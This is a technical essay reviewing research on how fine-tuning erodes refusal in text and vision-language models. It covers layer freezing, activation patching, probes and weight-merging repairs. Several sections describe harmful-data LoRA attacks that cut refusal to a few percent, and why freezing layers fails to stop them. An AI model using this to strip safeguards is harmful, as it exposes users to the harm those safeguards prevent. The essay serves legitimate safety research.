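Fine-tuning can weaken refusal as well as strengthen it, and what remains afterwards is evidence about how the model originally refused. If a model stops refusing but its activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, harm recognition has survived. If a small repair restores refusal, the fine-tuning probably didn't remove the earlier mechanism entirely.

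The second inference depends on how the model is repaired, because training it on new refusals might teach it to refuse from scratch. Suppose a weakened model refuses reliably again after 20 examples. If a version that never had safety training also learns to refuse reliably after 20, the quick recovery is no evidence that anything survived. If that version takes 500, something probably survived. Repairs that use no refusal examples, such as undoing part of a weight change, avoid this problem.

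### Damage from vision-language adaptation

In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) turned the text model LLaMA-2 Chat 7B into a VLM and compared the two. They first removed every training example that a text safety classifier or an image filter flagged as unsafe. They then froze the vision encoder and trained the projector, followed by the projector and language model together.

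Refusal weakened anyway. The attack success rate on harmful text requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while the average score on general language tests stayed at 51.4%. Zong and colleagues had similarly found that harmful training data explained only part of the damage in LLaVA. With images, the new VLM's attack success rate was 96.2%, but this has no baseline because the backbone can't take images. The VLM also refused fewer harmless requests (over-refusal on XSTest fell from 68.0% to 19.6%), so adaptation seems to have made the model less likely to refuse in general.

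To see where the model had changed, the researchers ran harmful questions through both versions and compared the activations at the last position. Cosine similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. The largest changes therefore came after layers 6 to 14, which an earlier study of text models had identified as this backbone's safety layers.

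The researchers then repeated the adaptation with different groups of layers frozen.

| Layers frozen during adaptation | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Accuracy on visual tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6–14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

Only freezing the safety layers helped. Freezing layers 15 to 31, including the ones that had changed most, left the model just as unsafe and damaged its visual ability. Again, how much a layer changed was a poor predictor of its importance for refusal.

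Even so, most of the damage to text refusal occurred with layers 6 to 14 frozen, and attack success was still about four times the backbone's rate. The size of the benefit from freezing is also uncertain, because the table's figures for the unfrozen model don't match the 54.4% and 96.2% that the paper reports elsewhere for what seems to be the same model. In a VLM built on Vicuna, freezing the safety layers lowered attack success on text from 58.7% to 47.6%.

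### Safety tuning after adaptation, and weight merging

Lee, Kim and colleagues also tried to restore safety with the mixed and post-hoc versions of VLGuard training. The table gives the results for the Vicuna version. The last two rows are for a VLM trained further on ordinary image conversations and a merge of that model with the post-hoc one.

| Checkpoint | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Over-refusal, XSTest | Accuracy on visual tests |
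|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (backbone) | 11.6% | – | 27.3% | – |
| VLM after adaptation | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1% |
| Mixed VLGuard | 51.1% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 60.9% |
| Post-hoc VLGuard | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9% |
| Extra chat training | 57.6% | 93.1% | 24.7% | 61.9% |
| Merged | 0.8% | 1.1% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

The mixed version learned to refuse harmful image requests while still complying with about half of the harmful text requests. Its image refusals can't have come simply from recovering the backbone's old behaviour, because its text refusals would then have recovered too. It may have learned something specific to VLGuard, such as the opening words that *Safety Mirage* identified.

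Post-hoc training on VLGuard restored refusal of harmful text, even though all of VLGuard's examples contain images. The training may have revived the backbone's refusal, but the model did not simply return to its earlier state, because the tuned VLM also refused 92.8% of XSTest's harmless questions, far more than Vicuna did.

Its loss of visual ability may be less serious than it looks. In the LLaMA-2 version, average visual accuracy fell from 64.3% to about 42%, almost entirely because of one test, MME, which fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. MME's questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score far above 2.0%. The model had probably started refusing these questions or answering in the wrong format.

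Lee, Kim and colleagues argue that adaptation and safety tuning have divergent objectives. Starting from the same LLaMA-2 VLM, they gave one copy more chat training and the other post-hoc VLGuard safety training. On harmful text questions, the chat-trained copy's activations stayed similar to the original's at every layer, while the safety-tuned copy's similarity to the original fell with depth, to nearly 0.7. This before-and-after comparison suggests that safety tuning changed how the VLM processed these questions much more than chat training did.

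A difference in cosine similarity with the starting activation doesn't show that chat training and safety training move activations in opposite directions. Suppose an activation starts at (10, 0), chat training moves it to (10, 1), and safety training moves it to (10, 10). Both moves are in the same direction, but the cosine similarities with the starting point are about 0.995 and 0.71.

The success of weight merging also makes it unlikely that the two are incompatible. If θ stands for a model's weights, the merged model is

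θ(merged) = α·θ(safety-tuned) + (1 − α)·θ(chat-trained)

The best α for the LLaMA-2 version was 0.4. Because both copies came from the same VLM, this is the same as adding 40% of the safety change and 60% of the chat change to that VLM. The merged model had attack success rates of 0.3% on text and 0.7% on images, and its visual accuracy recovered to 61.6%.

In the Vicuna version, merging cut over-refusal from 92.8% to 31.1% without making the model comply with harmful requests more often. The full safety change may have been much stronger than necessary. If so, reducing it could have moved harmless requests back below the threshold for refusal while leaving harmful ones above it. Adding 40% of the safety change without any chat training would test this. Merging involves no further training, but the result isn't clear evidence that the backbone's refusal survived, because one of the merged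 models had already learned new refusals from VLGuard.

### Narrow fine-tuning of a VLM

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) deliberately damaged a finished VLM, Gemma3-4B, by fine-tuning it on 1,500 photographs of faces, each paired with a question and a racially stereotyped answer. They then gave it 250 ordinary questions about other photographs and 150 text prompts on unrelated subjects. A judge model scored each reply for misalignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three replies to each prompt.

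The experiment used LoRA at several ranks, where a higher rank means more adjustable parameters. On image questions, the score rose from 1.37 before training to 39.12 at rank 8, 70.71 at rank 128 and 71.38 at rank 256. On text, it was 1.19 at rank 8 and 41.19 at rank 128. A text-only test would therefore have missed the damage at rank 8.

Gulati and Raval conclude that images bring out misaligned behaviour more readily. The training data may also have contributed, because every example included a photograph and the model may have learned to answer this way mainly when given one. The paper reports the same score, 39.12, for a model trained on data that was only 10% harmful, so one of these figures may be a mistake.

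The study is evidence that narrow training can damage a VLM's behaviour broadly. Its prompts were harmless, so the scores measure how often the model volunteers something harmful and can't show how the training affected its refusal of harmful requests.

To measure how concentrated the damage was, Gulati and Raval broke the tuned model's activations into perpendicular directions, ordered by size. If σ_i is the size along direction i, the share captured by the first k directions is

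share(k) = (σ_1² + … + σ_k²) / (σ_1² + … + σ_n²)

The first ten directions captured 60% to 70%, and the paper concludes that the misalignment lies in a small subspace. But the calculation uses the tuned model's activations, not their change from the original model. If the original activations were already this concentrated, the figure would not reflect an effect of training. Applying the formula to the differences between the two models' activations would be a better test.

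Neither of the two attempted repairs was complete. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated topic lowered the rank-128 score from 70.71 to 40.79. This repair used more data than the training that caused the damage, so it is hard to call it small, and it may have taught the model a new, harmless way of answering.

The other repair used no training. The researchers averaged the difference between the tuned and original activations at one layer and subtracted a multiple of it while the model ran. A multiple of 1 would undo the average change at that layer. At layer 20, a multiple of 1.1 lowered the score to 55.34, and 1.7 lowered it to 50.36. Much of the damage must therefore vary between prompts or come from later layers, since undoing the average change at layer 20 corrects neither.

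### Harm recognition after refusal fails

The remaining evidence comes from text models, where researchers have measured harm recognition directly. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct 3B and 7B on 10,000 worked answers to mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. The data had no harmful content, yet the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model.

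The effect is not universal. Zhu and colleagues found no cases where safety fell while reasoning ability held up in a 14B Qwen model, Gemma 3 4B, Ministral 3 3B, or the 3B Qwen model trained on a different mathematics dataset.

Zhu and colleagues trained two probes at each layer of the two affected models, before and after fine-tuning. One distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other predicted whether the model would refuse. After fine-tuning, the harm probe still reached an accuracy of 0.98 in both models, but the refusal probe fell to the majority-class baseline at every layer, no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still detect harm but no longer act on it.

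This fits the earlier evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. Refusal hadn't disappeared, however, as the tuned models still declined to fulfil 75% to 80% of the harmful requests. But the probe could no longer predict from the end of the prompt which requests they would answer. As with VisionReasoner-7B, the decision may come later, because the training answers all began with written reasoning. The tuned models' harmful answers were concentrated in responses with extended reasoning, which is consistent with this.

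The harm probe's high accuracy may also partly reflect differences in wording, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that word frequencies alone almost perfectly separate the harmful prompts in AdvBench from the harmless ones in Alpaca. They took both kinds of prompt from a single dataset instead.

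One study attacked six released text chat models from four families by fine-tuning each with LoRA on 5 to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After 100 examples, refusal of harmful requests fell from over 90% to at most 6%. The study also trained a probe on each original model to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the attacked model. Across the six models, the old probe still had an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier based only on word frequencies scored about 0.84.

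However, the attack had shifted the scores. Suppose harmless prompts originally score 1 and 2, harmful ones score 5 and 6, and the probe classifies anything above 4 as harmful. If training lowers every score by 3, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones, so the AUROC is still 1, but the probe now classifies every prompt as harmless. Something like this often happened in the attacked models. With its old threshold, the probe was at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 tests, compared with 50% for guessing. If later layers rely on a similar threshold, the model could fail to refuse harmful prompts even though a probe can still rank them above harmless ones.

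Three pretrained models that had never had safety training separated the same prompts almost as well as their safety-trained versions, with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 compared with 0.946 to 0.976. Most of the harm recognition that survived the attack therefore came from pretraining. The attacked models' results are good evidence that the attack did not erase harm recognition, but they provide little evidence about whether anything added by safety training survived.

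### Choosing layers with linear CKA

Zhu and colleagues wanted to protect refusal during reasoning training, so they needed to know which layers to protect. They compared the base and tuned models with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange the same prompts in the same way. X and Y hold the two models' activations at one layer, with a row for each prompt and the average row subtracted. Then

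CKA(X, Y) = ||YᵀX||² / (||XᵀX|| · ||YᵀY||)

Here ||·|| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A CKA of 1 means the arrangement is the same, apart from a rotation or a change of overall scale.

Suppose a base model's activations for four prompts are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If training rotates them all by 90 degrees, each prompt's new activation has a cosine similarity of 0 with its old one, but CKA between the old and new sets is still 1. If training instead moves the last two activations to (0, 0), CKA falls to about 0.71, because those two prompts now have the same activation.

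To find changes specific to safety, the researchers calculated

ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

A ratio above 1 means training rearranged harmful prompts more than harmless ones. It peaked at layers 20 to 26 of 36 in the 3B model, reaching 2.27, and at layers 15 to 19 of 28 in the 7B model, where it was 1.25 to 1.50. A high ratio can be meaningless when both changes are tiny, as at layer 2 of the 3B model, where it was 2.17 although the arrangement of the prompts had hardly changed.

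CKA also misses any shift that all the prompts share, because it subtracts the average. If training moved every harmful prompt the same distance towards compliance, CKA on those prompts would still be 1. Zhu and colleagues therefore also measured displacement along a direction s, which runs from compliance to refusal:

displacement = (activation after − activation before) · s

They then repeated the reasoning training with a penalty on the squared displacement at the chosen layers. In the 7B model, penalising layers 15 to 19 reduced the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 25.3% to 11.3%, partly because the model wrote extended reasoning less often. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 almost eliminated displacement there but did not restore safety. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 reduced the share from 20.3% to 10.0%.

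In the 3B model, displacement in later layers was about the same with the first penalty as without any penalty. The paper says this displacement "compensated" for the penalty, which sounds like relocation, but it seems more likely that the damage had always extended beyond layer 26 and the first penalty covered too little of it.

### Freezing the layers where refusal returns

Lee, Lee and colleagues tested relocation more directly. They ran each original model and its attacked version on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the attacked model's activations with the original's, both for the prompt and for every new token, and they repeated this at different depths. The transition layer is the earliest tested layer where the replacement restored at least half as much refusal as replacing the final layer's activations did.

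Refusal returned quite suddenly as the replacement was made at later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, substituting the original model's activations at layer 12 had almost no effect, while doing so at layer 15 restored refusal to between 77% and 91%. The attack had also changed the layers after 15, but they could evidently still produce refusals when they received the original activations. This is good evidence that part of the refusal mechanism survived, though the original model has to supply the missing signal.

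A natural defence is to freeze every layer up to about the transition and let the attacker train only the rest. When the attacker trained on 100 harmful examples, this defence failed to preserve explicit refusal, which stayed below 5% in all six text models. The table shows how the transition moved, with ranges across three training runs.

| Text model | Number of layers | Layers frozen | Transition, nothing frozen | Transition, layers frozen |
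|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0–17 | 15 | 27–28 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 32 | 0–15 | 15 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0–16 | 15–18 | 18 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0–20 | 19 | 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0–31 | 31 | 35–40 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 48 | 0–39 | 36–40 | 43 |

Some movement was inevitable because the original and attacked models are identical in the frozen layers. Replacing activations there has no effect, so if the attack succeeds, the transition must come after those layers. In several models, the transition moved only a few layers. In OLMo-2-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, the original transition was sometimes already above the frozen layers.

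The evidence of relocation is much stronger in Llama-3.1-8B, where the transition moved about ten layers beyond the frozen region. When the researchers froze only layers 0 to 5, the transition stayed at layer 15. They also tested the reverse replacement, copying layer-28 activations into the original model from the model attacked with layers 0 to 17 frozen. Refusal fell from about 94% to zero. Copying activations from a harmlessly fine-tuned model left refusal at 78% to 85%, so the attack had disrupted refusal at a different place in the model.

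Freezing did preserve some safer behaviour. Across the six models, the share of replies that a safety classifier rated safe despite containing no standard refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Counting refusal phrases would miss these replies, many of which repeated the request and then called it illegal or unethical.

Freezing also worked better against small amounts of harmful data. After fine-tuning on five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 5% of harmful requests when no layers were frozen, but 91% to 96% when layers 0 to 17 were frozen. Freezing the last 18 layers instead left refusal at 16% to 24%. The protection from freezing had collapsed by 25 examples.

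Lee, Kim and colleagues found that freezing layers 6 to 14 of LLaMA-2 Chat reduced the damage from vision-language adaptation. Lee, Lee and colleagues froze the same layers of that backbone while training on 100 harmful examples, and refusal still fell from at least 99% to at most 10%. The difference in training data helps explain these results. Ordinary adaptation data doesn't train the model to give harmful answers, so any damage to refusal is a side effect, which freezing the right layers can limit. When the examples themselves are harmful, training keeps changing the unfrozen layers until the model complies.

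A different repair undid part of the damage without adding any refusal examples. A LoRA update is a sum of components, here 16 for each weight matrix. Removing the two largest restored refusal to between 76% and 100% in four of the text models, whereas removing two random components never raised it above 26%. The random ones were usually smaller, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The repair became much less effective in Llama-3.1-8B when the attack trained more kinds of weights for longer, restoring refusal to only 34% on average after eight passes through the data.

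### Why losing refusal is not safety training in reverse

The parts of the model that further training changes when it weakens refusal may not be the parts that safety training changed to produce it. Refusal depends on several steps, and further training can stop it by disrupting any one of them. When Lee, Lee and colleagues allowed the attack to change only the first four layers, refusal fell to 32% or less in all six text models. Changing only the last four layers reduced it to 16% or less in five of them. If the location of the damage showed where refusal was, these results would place it at both ends of the network.

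Harmful fine-tuning is also a simpler task than safety fine-tuning. In the models tested for this, over-refusal fell to zero along with refusal of harmful requests. A model can produce this result by answering everything, without using information about harm. Safety fine-tuning has to make the model refuse some requests and answer others, so it must connect refusal to something that distinguishes them.

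These were text models, and most of the attacks changed only their attention weights. Allowing all the weights in Llama-3.1-8B's layers to change gave much the same result, so the choice of weights probably doesn't explain why freezing failed. VLMs could still behave differently, since an image gives a harmful request another route to the text decoder. To find out whether safety fine-tuning itself can relocate refusal, researchers would need to freeze the VLM layers it normally changes most, repeat the training, and see whether refusal rises as much when only the other layers can change.
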